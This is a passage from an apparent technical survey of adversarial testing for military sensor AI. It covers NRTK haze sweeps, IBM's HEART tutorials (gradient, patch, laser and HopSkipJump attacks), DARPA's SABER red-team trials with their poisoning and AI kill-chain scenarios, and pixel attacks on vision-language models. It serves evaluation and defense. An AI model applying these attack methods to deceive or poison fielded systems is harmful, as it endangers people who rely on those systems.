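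NRTK users can make this mistake too. Kitware's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* recommends a simple brightness control for extreme lighting, so a realistic dusk test would also need the noise module. The guide also lists clouds, video compression errors and viewing angles absent from the training data, but it doesn't assign a simulation to any of them. NRTK's standard functions therefore probably would not have reproduced the change of angle in the Air Force case.

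Kitware's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes NRTK as a screening tool, unsuitable for predicting field performance precisely or for use as the only test of a model. In February 2026, Kitware was still comparing NRTK's simulated images with real degraded ones. NRTK's default settings are for an ordinary color camera, and it doesn't simulate the full physics of infrared or radar.

### From a curve to an operating limit

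In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis use NRTK to measure how haze affects detection in one drone photograph. Their detector found 23 people and vehicles in the clear picture. They applied 30 levels of haze, from a factor of 0 to 2.7, and scored each result against those detections using a form of average precision. The score fell almost in a straight line from 1 to about zero at a factor of 2.5. They conclude that using the detector above a haze factor of 1.5 would require countermeasures or retraining.

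That limit is generous. On a straight line from 1 to zero, the score at a factor of 1.5 is

$$1 - \frac{1.5}{2.5} = 0.4,$$

so the detector would already have lost 60 percent of its score. A force that needed 0.8 would have to stop at 0.5. Kitware itself advises testers to decide what loss they can accept before they run the test.

The score also measures only the detections lost to haze. If a detector finds 70 percent of vehicles in clear air and keeps 80 percent of those detections in haze, it finds 56 percent of the vehicles in haze. Military testers would need many pictures with known vehicles in them and a haze scale that a weather officer could use. Kitware's *Haze Simulation Module* describes its haze as an approximation of scattering, and its haze factor isn't a visibility in kilometers.

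Vinaykumar and Kamasani use a standard formula that makes the conversion possible. Haze mixes each pixel's true brightness $J$ with the brightness $A$ of the haze:

$$I = Jt + A(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\tau}.$$

The optical depth $\tau$ measures how much haze lies between the camera and the target. The table gives invented results for a vehicle detector, with 400 vehicles at each haze level.

| Optical depth | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
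|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found | 92% | 90% | 86% | 78% | 61% | 24% |

If the mission requires the detector to find 80 percent of vehicles, a cautious tester looks for a measured rate of 84 percent, because a rate near 80 percent measured on 400 vehicles has a margin of error of about 4 points. A straight line between the results at optical depths of 0.5 and 0.75 reaches 84 percent at about 0.56.

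A common definition of visibility, $V$, is the distance at which only 2 percent of an object's contrast remains, which corresponds to an optical depth of 3.91. In even haze, optical depth grows in proportion to distance. For a target at distance $R$, the limit therefore becomes

$$V \ge \frac{3.91\,R}{0.56}.$$

The crew can rely on the detector at 500 meters if visibility is at least 3.5 kilometers. The formula gives a minimum visibility of 7 kilometers for a vehicle at 1 kilometer and 14 kilometers for one at 2 kilometers. These longer distances need their own curves, though, because the vehicle also covers fewer pixels, so varying only the haze would understate the visibility needed.

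Someone also has to notice when conditions exceed the limit. A weather report can warn of haze, but not of an unfamiliar landscape. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* discusses software that detects unfamiliar data after deployment, which would have to run quickly on a drone's limited hardware.

### What enterprise products offer

The large vendors' current documentation describes attacks but not sweeps of this kind. Of the products discussed earlier, only RIME, which Cisco has since replaced, and the tools from the vision specialists Advai and NavInfo have documented tests for natural degradation.

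Technical difficulty can't explain the gap. A degradation sweep doesn't need gradients or a search, and the haze curve took 30 queries, compared with more than 3,000 for Mindgard's Boundary Attack. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran their whole audit on one consumer graphics card. A customer could write a similar sweep around Dreadnode's software, but NRTK already does this for free.

### Ordinary testing or security testing?

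There is a good case for leaving degraded data to ordinary performance testers, who have the images and know the sensor. The usual remedies are more training data, a better camera or a rule against flying in fog, and a vendor of attack software has no special knowledge of any of these.

An enemy can exploit a known weakness by choosing when to fight. *Russia turns to an old ally in its war against Ukrainian drones* (Lee) reports that Russia timed several large ground assaults in October 2025 to coincide with bad weather. Fog, rain and cloud made small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones unreliable or kept them on the ground. This is evidence that armies time attacks for bad weather, though much of the benefit came from drones that couldn't fly or pilots who couldn't see, rather than from AI models failing. The newsletter Trench Art suggests that drones with AI-assisted targeting need less help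 in fog. That would be worth measuring, because fog also hides the target from the model's camera.

The enemy's choice changes how testers should score the results. Suppose a detector misses 10 percent of vehicles on clear days, 30 percent on hazy days and 70 percent on snowy days, which make up 80, 15 and 5 percent of the season. On average it misses 16 percent. An enemy who can wait for snow faces a detector that misses 70 percent. If each day's weather were independent, a commander willing to wait ten days would have about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one snowy day. (The numbers are invented, and real snow comes in spells, which would lower that chance.)

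Waiting for bad weather or dusk also requires no access to the model. In the decal study by Shrestha and colleagues, the computed pattern raised the detectors' miss rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over an ordinary design, while dusk alone blinded all three detectors in *AegisBench*. The tests used different detectors, and an army would normally switch to thermal cameras after dark. Even so, an enemy planning to use a printed pattern would have reason to consider attacking at dusk instead. Armies can also create bad conditions with smoke or with dust from their vehicles.

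Performance testers should therefore measure the curves, and security testers should help decide which points on them matter. A vendor's search software could help by looking for the worst combination of haze, light, distance and blur that an enemy could wait for or create. With five levels of each, there are only 625 combinations to try.

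## Test tools and field exercises built for defense

The US Defense Department funds attack software that anyone can download for free, and field trials in which a team of attackers tries to stop real vehicles and drones. The software is quick to learn but works on stored pictures. The trials test whole machines outdoors, but they cover only two kinds of machine and have so far produced no public results.

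### ART and HEART

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free library of attacks and defenses. IBM started the project and gave it to a branch of the Linux Foundation in July 2020. LF AI & Data Foundation's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists 39 attack modules and support for images, tables, audio and video. Besides evasion, ART covers poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (recovering facts about the training data). Users write a short Python program that loads a model, picks an attack and sets its limits. This takes more skill than filling in a vendor's form, but it lets the tester control every setting. A tester who has the model file can also use its gradients, which most of the commercial products discussed earlier can't access.

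HEART, short for Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, adapts part of ART for Defense Department testers. It sorts its methods by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make and how much the attacker knows. IBM built HEART with JATIC, a Pentagon program for AI test software, and emphasized drones and surveillance, according to *DATAWorks*, a presentation on the two libraries. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office funds HEART and also funded NRTK, the toolkit for degraded images. HEART follows JATIC's shared software conventions, so a tester can prepare a model once and run several of the program's tools on it.

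HEART handles object detectors properly because it reads the boxes as well as the labels and computes average precision. But it covers much less than ART. It currently tests only vision models, and only against evasion, though IBM plans to add the other three kinds of attack. The guides listed in HEART's *Object Detection How-To Guides* cover image classification and object detection, but not radar, sonar or radio signals. A tester could load a thermal picture as an ordinary image, but would face the problems described earlier.

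### Following the drone tutorial

HEART's *DoD Tutorial* follows Amelia, a fictional Defense Department engineer who has to test a drone's object detector. To explain why such testing matters, IBM gives the example of a nearly invisible sticker that makes a detector mistake a tank for a civilian car.

Amelia starts with five street scenes from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and resizes each to 800 by 800 pixels. Her detector is a general-purpose model with labels for everyday things such as "person", "truck" and "giraffe", but none for a tank or a launcher. Before any further changes to the images, its average precision is 1, the highest possible score.

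The perfect score is automatic because the code takes the detector's own answers, keeps those with more than 90 percent confidence and treats them as the truth. If a scene contains 40 cars and the detector confidently finds 25, the other 15 are left out of the test. The detector's output on these streets also includes labels for skis, a snowboard and a cell phone. Some of those may be low-confidence guesses that the 90 percent rule removes, but a tester should compare the output with labels made by people before running any attacks.

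Next, HEART runs projected gradient descent, the white-box attack that changes every pixel slightly. The settings cap each change at 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255, but allow only a single step of 0.01. Assuming the usual per-pixel cap, that step changes each pixel by at most about 2.5 levels, a third of the permitted change. Even so, average precision drops from 1 to 0.085. Under attack, the detector reports people where there are none, misses many vehicles and labels some trucks as snowboards.

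In its closing summary, HEART describes this attack as the worst case for a model whose internals the enemy knows. The method can approach the worst case within its budget only if it takes many steps. A tester who copied these settings and found that a model held up would learn very little.

Amelia then tries a defense, using HEART to compress each picture as a JPEG at a quality setting of 25 out of 100, which removes much of the fine pixel noise. Average precision rises from 0.085 to 0.274. Many drones already compress their video, so some fielded systems may have a weak form of this defense.

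Amelia got the 0.274 by attacking the undefended detector and passing the results to the defended one, because HEART can't compute gradients through the compression. An enemy who knew about the compression could search for changes that survive it. IBM acknowledges this limitation in the tutorial.

The printed code has another problem. Between the two tests, it replaces the detector's answers on the clean pictures with its answers on the attacked ones, then uses the replacements as the truth for the defended detector. Anyone who runs the steps in order would therefore measure how closely the defended detector's answers match the fooled detector's, and couldn't compare 0.274 with 0.085. The tutorial also never scores the defended detector on clean pictures, so Amelia doesn't learn how much the compression reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

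### Patches and laser beams in software

Amelia's last attack is a patch, which should be harder to remove by compression. The software computes a colorful circle 50 pixels across and pastes it near the top left corner of one picture, where it covers about 0.3 percent of the frame. At the 5.6 centimeters per pixel used in the decal study, the circle would be a disk 2.8 meters wide.

The patch only loosely imitates a physical attack. It sits in a corner of the image rather than on a vehicle. In a single still image it could be a sheet on the ground, but in video from a moving drone, a pattern could stay in that corner only if it were stuck to the lens. The attack can rotate and distort the patch during the search, as in expectation over transformation, but the tutorial sets both to zero and varies only the size. HEART's *Patch Attack* warns that changes in lighting or orientation can weaken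 a printed patch, so turning these settings on would make the test more realistic.

IBM reports that Amelia sees fewer boxes on the patched picture and concludes that the patch defeats the defense. The printed code doesn't support this, because it never runs either detector on the patched picture. The boxes it draws there come from the undefended detector's earlier run on the clean picture. Unless IBM made the published pictures with a different version of the code, the missing boxes show only that the two detectors already disagreed without the patch. The tutorial gives no score for the patch.

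A separate guide, HEART's *How to Simulate Black Box Attacks*, uses ten overhead pictures and a classifier with six labels, including "fishing vessel" and "engineering vehicle". One attack draws a laser beam across each picture. It searches over four numbers (the beam's color, angle, position and width), whereas a pixel attack on the same picture can choose more than 150,000. The classifier got eight pictures right without the beam and five with it. If the beam fooled three of those eight, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent. The software doesn't calculate whether a real laser could produce such a streak from a given distance.

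The guide also runs HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. For eight of the ten pictures, the attack found no starting point and returned the original unchanged. The settings allowed it one random guess at a starting point, while a later run in the same guide allows 100. A product that reported only a success rate could make a model look robust when the search had failed.

| Attack in HEART's guides | What the attacker needs | What changes | Digital or physical? |
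|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | Model's internal weights | Every pixel, slightly | Digital |
| HopSkipJump | Model's label | Every pixel | Digital |
| Patch | Model's internal weights | A small circle, strongly | Digital imitation of a printed pattern |
| Laser beam | Model's output | A colored streak | Digital imitation of a beam |

Every attack in the table edits a file, including the two that imitate something physical. HEART's *Overview* calls patches an essential part of any test suite because an attacker could physically make them. That is a good reason to include them, but a physical test still requires printing a patch and flying a drone over it.

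Most of the faults are in the teaching material, and a competent engineer could correct them in a day. The library is still a reasonable way to find out whether a camera model is fragile at all. Testers can see each mistake because the code is public, but a vendor's customer usually can't check whether a score is based on the wrong answers.

### Armory and GARD

DARPA helped pay for ART's development through an earlier program called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which ran in the first half of the 2020s and focused on defenses. Two Six Technologies built Armory under GARD. The software packages a model, data set, attack and defense so that different teams can repeat the same test. Armory used ART for many of its attacks.

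Besides photographs, Armory's scenarios covered speech, video and a data set that pairs satellite radar with ordinary satellite images. The labels in that data set are types of land, though, so it has the same limitation for military users as Mindgard's satellite pictures. GARD gave the Pentagon better ways to compare defenses in the laboratory, but no way to tell which attacks would work on a battlefield.

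### SABER and its eight points of attack

DARPA's current program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to close that gap with field trials. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), earlier demonstrations mostly gave researchers full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so they may not reflect military operations. In its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treats laboratory success rates as an upper bound. Whether attacks come close to that bound in practice is an open question.

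Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, who runs SABER, told bidders that no adequate tools exist for this kind of testing. His slide in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) illustrates the point with pictures credited to ART and to Counterfit, a Microsoft attack tool. The criticism also applies to HEART, which inherits ART's attacks.

Bastian's diagram shows the path of data from the battlefield through sensors, storage and training to the model in use, and marks eight places where an enemy could interfere.

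| Point | What the attacker does | When the damage appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the surroundings so that the system collects misleading training data | After retraining |
| 2 | Manipulates a sensor directly | At once, or after retraining |
| 3 | Corrupts the feed from sensor to data store | After retraining |
| 4 | Breaks into the database and alters the data | After retraining |
| 5 | Alters the model itself | When the altered model goes into use |
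| 6 | Degrades the data reaching the model in use | At once |
| 7 | Probes the model to copy it or recover its training data | Later, by helping another attack |
| 8 | Shows the model an adversarial patch, or a trigger for a hidden flaw planted earlier | At once |

HEART currently covers part of point 8. ART adds software for altering training data and copying models, but its tests start with the attacker already in the database or able to query the model. SABER's tests include gaining that access. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Bastian's complaint that such work has been "overly focused on the model".

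Attackers may use four kinds of method, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE: physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare. They can also combine them into a sequence that DARPA calls an AI kill chain. For instance, intruders might steal the model's weights from a vehicle's computer, use them to compute a patch, print it on material that doesn't glare in the sun and lay it beside the route. Each step can fail, so a chain is less likely to succeed than its strongest part. If the theft works half the time and the patch works 60 percent of the time, the whole chain works 30 percent of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

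In SABER, the attack has to go through the AI. An attacker may change the model's weights so that a vehicle steers badly, but may not take over the steering directly. This rule keeps SABER from becoming an ordinary hacking exercise, but it also means the trials could miss an enemy's easiest option, the objection Gilmer and colleagues raised against tests built on labeling errors.

Poisoning is one reason to test more than the finished model. DARPA gives the example of an intruder who alters the training data so that the model fails in one environment but still does well on test ranges. The finished model would probably pass a test in software or on those ranges. SABER includes a retraining pipeline, but DARPA told bidders it couldn't guarantee that the defenders would train on the poisoned data.

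### What the attackers know

SABER plans four levels of attacker access: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge of the model. DARPA's published answer doesn't define hidden-box, but the bidder who asked called it "no box", so it presumably means that attackers can't even query the model. An enemy who first sees a drone when it flies overhead would be in this position. Most attack software handles this level worst, because neither gradient searches nor repeated queries are possible.

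The call for proposals is stricter than this list suggests, because it promises the attackers no passwords, planted backdoors or model weights in advance. In later answers to bidders, DARPA says the team will receive different amounts of information, to see how much each level helps. The team may have to gain white-box access on its own in some runs and receive it in others. The comparison would be useful either way, because if an attack stops the vehicle only with white-box access, guarding the model file may protect the vehicle better than retraining the model.

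SABER focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that interpret data rather than generate text or images. DARPA told bidders to expect small models running on graphics chips aboard a drone and ruled out language models as targets. When one bidder asked whether experience attacking language models would count if the tactics carried over, DARPA replied, "There is likely some relevance in red-teaming LLMs that could be transferred."

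That answer is weak evidence about software because it is polite and concerns a team's experience. Bastian told SIGNAL Media more bluntly that industry was working on generative AI and was "not focused on classic machine learning" in battlefield systems. Bastian added that this was good from DARPA's point of view, presumably because it left that work for the agency.

### The vehicle and the drone

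The first series of trials uses a self-driving ground vehicle that must cross rough terrain to a goal. It will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, lidar and radar. The attackers try to confuse the software that locates the vehicle, labels the terrain and builds a three-dimensional map. If they succeed, the vehicle should plan worse routes and slow down. The main measure is its average speed.

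Measuring a vehicle's speed can reveal effects that a detector's score would miss. If the vehicle's lidar corrects a fooled camera, the vehicle loses no speed, and DARPA expects the attackers to deal with several sensors at once. But average speed can also hide harm. An attack that made a ditch look like flat ground might raise the vehicle's speed until it fell in, and the result would depend on how the testers count a crash.

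In the second series, a drone with rotors flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the attackers try to reduce the share of missions it completes. The drone has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one, and it uses AI to keep going when jamming cuts off its pilot. The testers also plan to examine the decisions of a person supervising the system and how noticeable the attacks are, since an operator who spots a garish patch can send the drone around it.

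Each SABER series lasts nine months and includes four experiments of at least a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. The first experiment uses only existing tools, to establish a baseline. The attackers can revise their methods between experiments, so SABER simulates an enemy who learns much more closely than a one-time test would.

### Scoring the attackers

DARPA scores the attacking team, not the vehicle. The formula is

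$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle averages 20 kilometers an hour normally and 12 under attack, $P$ is 0.6. $T$ is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and $C$ is its cost, both scaled between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta_P$, $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ add up to 1. A lower $P$, $T$ or $C$ means a better attack and a higher $R$.

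Suppose $P = 0.6$, $T = 0.5$ and $C = 0.4$, with equal weights. Then

$$R = \frac{3}{0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4} = 2.0.$$

DARPA wants $R$ to rise above the baseline by 10 percent in month three, 20 percent in month six and 40 percent in month nine. A 20 percent gain here means $R = 2.4$, so the three values have to add up to 1.25 instead of 1.5. The table shows two ways to get there and one odd case. The last column gives $P$ a weight of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. (All the values are invented.)

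| Attack | P | T | C | R, equal weights | R, mostly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| More damage | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Same damage, faster and cheaper | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| No damage, instant and free | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

With equal weights, a team can meet the 20 percent target without slowing the vehicle any further, and doing nothing scores highest. DARPA can prevent this by giving damage most of the weight, and it intends to set the weights to suit each operation. It also describes the formula as a way to find a range of useful trade-offs, and a cheap attack that any infantry unit could carry out may well matter more than a slightly stronger one that takes a month. But a 40 percent rise in $R$ doesn't by itself show whether the vehicle is in more danger or the attack has become cheaper to print.

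Bastian's slides make the formula harder to interpret. They list mission failure rate as the measure of the drone's performance under attack, which would make $P$ rise as the attack got better. The call for proposals uses the same measure with and without the attack, so $P$ should be the success rate under attack divided by the normal success rate. The slides also call $1/R$ a proxy for security risk, but $1/R$ falls when the attackers improve, so a lower value would have to mean a higher risk.

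The number of missions limits how precise $R$ can be. Suppose a drone completes 18 of 20 missions normally and 11 of 20 under attack. $P$ is then 0.61, but its 95 percent range runs from about 0.40 to 0.93. With $T$ and $C$ at their baseline values and equal weights, $R$ could be from about 1.6 to 2.3. The 10 percent gain due in month three would be well inside that range. More flights would narrow the range, but the team can fly only a limited number in a week, especially if it also wants to compare levels of access.

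DARPA also plans to decide how to scale time and cost only after seeing the baseline. An attack that takes five days to prepare has a $T$ of 0.5 if the longest allowed preparation is 10 days, but 0.25 if it is 20 days, and that change alone raises $R$ from 2.0 to 2.4. Values of $R$ are therefore comparable within one series of trials, but probably not between the vehicle and the drone.

### Contracts and results

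At least three companies won SABER contracts in 2026. In February, BAE Systems received $3.9 million and Lockheed Martin $4.7 million, according to two Military & Aerospace Electronics articles, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) and *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The contractors build attacks and share the lessons with the system's owners. The headlines are a little misleading, since DARPA told bidders that SABER was not interested in defense.

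In May, Kitware (2026) announced the third contract, worth $4 million over two years. Kitware leads the work on physical attacks, and its partner is Scientific Systems Company, which specializes in autonomous systems. Kitware also makes NRTK, so it works on both natural degradation and deliberate attacks, which may help it tell the two apart in field data.

None of the three mainly sells AI security software. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), the record of Lockheed Martin's contract, lists 51 bids, and HigherGov (2026) lists the same number for BAE's. If these three are the only winners, about 6 percent of bids succeeded, compared with 99 percent of offers for the SHIELD contract that HiddenLayer joined. A SABER award is therefore much better evidence of relevant skill than a SHIELD award. The absence of security vendors is weaker evidence about their skill, because some may not have bid,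 others may work as subcontractors, and DARPA may have made awards that it hasn't publicized. Bidders also needed clearances and storage for secret material, which would have excluded many young software companies regardless of the quality of their tools.

Lockheed Martin's contract runs from February 2026 to January 2028. If DARPA's 24-month schedule started with the contract, the vehicle trials run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone trials from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the four vehicle experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026. DARPA's program page lists no results, and none appear to be public elsewhere.

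Readers can infer little from this silence about how the trials went, because participants need a secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication in advance. These restrictions have good reasons, since a report that a certain patch stops a certain vehicle would be useful to an enemy. But they also prevent outsiders from checking whether cheap software tests predict field results. DARPA could run the same attacks in HEART and outdoors, then publish only how often the two tests ranked them in the same order. That would allow much of the check without revealing how to carry out an attack.

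### Sensors outside the trials

SABER's two machines differ in viewpoint, lighting, movement and sensors. Bastian argues that, because of this variety, methods developed on them should apply to new battlefield systems. That seems reasonable for another camera drone or self-driving truck, which would face many of the same difficulties, such as glare, dust and changing angles. It is much less convincing for a submarine's sonar. Both SABER machines sense light, heat or radio waves through air over fairly short distances, so a team would learn nothing from the trials about how an added sound changes over five kilometers of seawater.

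The planned trials include no sonar and no model that classifies intercepted transmissions, the usual task in signals intelligence. One bidder asked about drones whose radio receivers use AI to detect and identify signals, and DARPA replied that this would be fine if the receiver enabled the AI to do its job. Radio models therefore aren't strictly excluded, but neither series has a mission built around one. The ground vehicle's radar is for navigation, so an attack on it would reveal little about a SAR model that has to identify a tank from an aircraft many kilometers away.

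A navy or signals agency would therefore need its own exercises. As a rough guide to the price, SABER's three known contracts total about $12.6 million for two machines, not counting the government's own team, the test ranges or the vehicles.

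## How far enterprise products carry over to sensor models

A navy that wants a field exercise for its sonar models would have to organize one itself, but it could buy an enterprise attack-simulation product this month. The serious case for buying one rests on five premises: evasion attacks affect learned models in general, an adapter can connect a new sensor, a digital test is a cheap first screen, armed forces are adopting models that these products already test, and the software around a sensor model has ordinary weaknesses.

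### One attack library for many inputs

Researchers have fooled models that process photographs, radar images, sonar charts and radio signals, often with the same few algorithms. Dheekonda and colleagues use this overlap to let a customer test chatbots and image classifiers with one product.

Of the 46 attacks in the paper's catalogue, however, 41 target language models, four target conventional models, and one combines images, sound and text. The software sorts its findings into 15 categories, such as leaked passwords, biased answers and misused tools, but none covers a sensor model failing to detect a launcher. The paper's only case study is an attack on Llama Scout, a language model, so it shows that the design works for chatbots but not that it works for sensor models.

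The search algorithms do carry over. The four attacks on conventional models need only the model's output for each candidate, and a candidate doesn't have to be an image. A tester could search over changes to the scene instead of changes to the pixels. The software would generate positions for four reflectors, a simulator would compute the radar image, and the model would label it, much as in Lemeire and colleagues' study.

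The objection is that the changes an enemy can make and the sensing chain differ for every sensor, and the vendor's library includes neither. HopSkipJump, for example, repeatedly searches along the line between a misclassified input and the original. This works for a reflector's position, because anyointermediate point is another possible position, but a chart halfway between two sonar charts is usually one that no sound could produce. The part that does carry over is already available free in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

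### Adding a sensor through an adapter

A vendor could reply that customers can supply the missing parts. Microsoft's red team writes in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that users of its free attack software can easily add a target or technique it lacks. That is believable for a model that already runs on a laboratory server, where an engineer might need a few days to write code that sends radio samples and reads back a label.

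The adapter costs the vendor less than the other requirements: correctly labeled recordings, a simulator for the sensor, and some field trials to check the simulator against. Even the US Navy, which owns the sonars, is short of recordings. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, one of its teams is building a virtual underwater drone that produces physics-based sonar data in real time, partly because real data collection is limited.

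A small market makes these costs harder to recover. As an invented example, suppose a sonar module costs $3 million to develop. If five navies buy it, each has to pay $600,000 for the vendor to break even. A chatbot module with the same development cost and 3,000 customers would need only $1,000 from each. A navy could instead lend the vendor its simulator and recordings, and the vendor would supply the search for attacks and the reports. That seems the most realistic way to carry an enterprise product over to sonar, but it requires staff with security clearances and a navy willing to share.

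### A digital test as a first screen

A digital test takes minutes and a field trial takes weeks, so it seems sensible to run the digital test first and spend the field budget on whatever fails. Whether this works depends on how well passing or failing the digital test predicts the result in the field.

An enemy outside the network can use a failure only if something in the scene produces a similar change, that change keeps working as the view shifts, and the tracker and the operator don't correct the error. An intruder who can edit the file itself, as with the sonar chart, is an exception. Microsoft's team also warns that attacks that target only a model may not translate into weaknesses in the finished system.

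A model may pass only because the search was too weak, as in the HopSkipJump run that returned eight of ten pictures unaltered. If the rules allowed only small pixel changes, the test also did not cover patches, nets, reflectors and fog.

A screen has to separate good models from bad ones, and a test that nearly every model fails can't do that. Undefended detectors tend to collapse under attacks on stored images, as the ones in the desert study and in HEART's tutorial did. The table compares such a test with one that renders the vehicle from many viewpoints. It assumes that 30 percent of models have a weakness an enemy could exploit in the field. (All the rates are invented.)

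| Test | Exploitable models that fail | Other models that fail | Chance that a failing model is exploitable | Chance that a passing model is exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Rendered views | 80% | 30% | 53% | 11% |

A failed pixel test raises the buyer's estimate that a model is exploitable only from 30 to 31 percent. A pass is more informative, but only 8.5 percent of models pass. The rendered test is the better screen, even though it misses more of the exploitable models. Buyers can use its results to decide which models to test outdoors first, but the 11 percent risk that remains after a pass may be too high to skip the outdoor trial.

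A pixel test can help a team compare versions of a model, even if it doesn't predict how the model will perform outdoors. A team that retrains its model every week can run the same test on each version. If the new version fails under a change half as large as the one that made the previous version fail, something in the training has changed and an engineer should find out what.

### Vision-language models in military perception

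A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Enterprise products already simulate attacks on chatbots that accept pictures, so much of the mismatch between these products and military models would disappear if drones and analysts came to rely on vision-language models.

Research on military uses of vision-language models is easy to find, but none of the following examples is a fielded system. *Tactical Decision for Multi-UGV Confrontation with a Vision-Language Model-Based Commander* (2025) uses one such model to describe the scene for a group of simulated ground robots in combat. *DroneGround* (2026) aims to identify what a drone is carrying, but it describes this use of vision-language models as largely unexplored. The TNO team that sorted Ukrainian vehicle pictures also used a general image-and-text model.

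The models also still do poorly on overhead video. *RSVideo* (2026) tests them with 2,731 tasks. Even with the paper's own training method, the best of 26 open models reached 40.63 percent accuracy. The models had trouble with small details and with things that appeared only briefly, and a truck seen from a drone is often both small and briefly visible. The test covered only open models, so closed commercial ones may do better.

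Armed forces are still ordering plain detection systems. Naval Today's *Five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers to get AI vessel detection tech* (2026) reports one such order from October. A small conventional detector can find ships in an image and runs more easily on limited hardware. DARPA also ruled out language models as SABER targets, granting only that experience in attacking them probably had some relevance.

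Where vision-language models do get used, the old image attacks work on them. In NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, published in January 2026, the chipmaker's researcher showed a model called PaliGemma 2 a red traffic light and asked whether to stop or go. The attacker could change the picture but not the question. If $z_{\text{stop}}$ and $z_{\text{go}}$ are the model's scores for the two words, the attack looks for a change $d$ that lowers

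$$L(d) = z_{\text{stop}}(x+d) - z_{\text{go}}(x+d).$$

This is projected gradient descent with words in place of class labels. After four steps, "stop" still led "go" by 1.3 on a logarithmic scale, so "go" was about a quarter as likely. After 20 steps, "go" led by 8.1, which made it about 3,400 times as likely as "stop". The same method could make the model answer "eject", a word that the designers of a traffic system are unlikely to have planned for. This risk is new because a conventional detector can only choose among its fixed labels.

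The attack needed the model's weights and control of every pixel. NVIDIA also computed a patch that filled only a white square in the picture, but found that it would probably fail as a real sticker because its position had to be exact to the pixel. The company recommends expectation over transformation to make patches sturdier. *Adversarial Vision Degrades VLM*, an entry in the testing vendor Promptfoo's database, lists the same kind of white-box pixel attack against two other models, LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision. For a vision-language model on a drone, the question is therefore again what an enemy can do to the scene.

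*Laundering AI Authority* argues that pixel attacks, long mostly theoretical, matter more now that people trust vision-language models on social platforms and in search engines, where an attacker can upload an altered file directly. An intelligence analyst who asks a model about photographs from social media creates a similar opening, though a drone's camera does not. An enemy could post a doctored picture of a convoy and wait for someone to collect it. The way enterprise products deliver attacks is realistic for that use.

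Written words may be a better physical attack than computed patterns. Microsoft's team found one vision-language model much easier to manipulate through text laid over a picture than through typed text, and Palo Alto Networks' image attacks work in a similar way. Words are also easy to paint on a truck. At the decal study's resolution of 5.6 centimeters per pixel, if a letter has to be about ten pixels tall to be legible, it would measure 56 centimeters and fit on a roof. But Microsoft was trying to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot, so its result doesn't show whether the words "civilian ambulance" on a launcher would change a military model's answer. A vendor could test that cheaply with the tools it already has.

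### The software around the model

Sensor models run on ordinary computers, with ordinary software to decode video, store files and install updates. Microsoft's team found a flaw in this kind of software in a commercial video-processing service, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. A specially made video file could make the program contact computers on the company's private network. The service's developers fixed this by updating FFmpeg and cutting off its network access.

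A drone's ground station also decodes video, and it may well use old components. Scanning a model file for malicious code, as HiddenLayer's product does, works the same way whether the model reads radar images or email. This premise has the fewest problems because the weakness doesn't depend on the sensor.

Microsoft's case supports buying security software in general more than buying attack simulation. A conventional vulnerability scanner can find an outdated version of FFmpeg, which a prompt library can't do. The attacker in that case could also upload a file, whereas a drone's video comes from its own camera over a protected link, which an enemy would first have to break into. Even a fully patched ground station would still display whatever a fooled detector reports.

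### Project AMMO

The US Navy has used enterprise AI software on military sensor models in a project that has run for four years. Its underwater drones search for mines with sonar and cameras, and recognition models pick out suspicious shapes. Bloomberg reports that the models need frequent retraining because sandy, rocky and debris-covered seabeds look different. In 2022 the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, started Project AMMO to speed up retraining. They chose five companies: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI, and Weights & Biases. ExecutiveBiz reports that other organizations, including Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, supplied the models.

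Domino's platform ties the tools together, and Latent AI's software gets the models onto the drones. Fiddler and Arize watch for changes in the data. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* describes software that maps image embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model condenses each picture. Similar pictures get similar numbers, so developers can group them and compare recent missions with the training data. If $p_k$ is the share of training images in group $k$ and $q_k$ the share of recent ones, a simple measure of the change is

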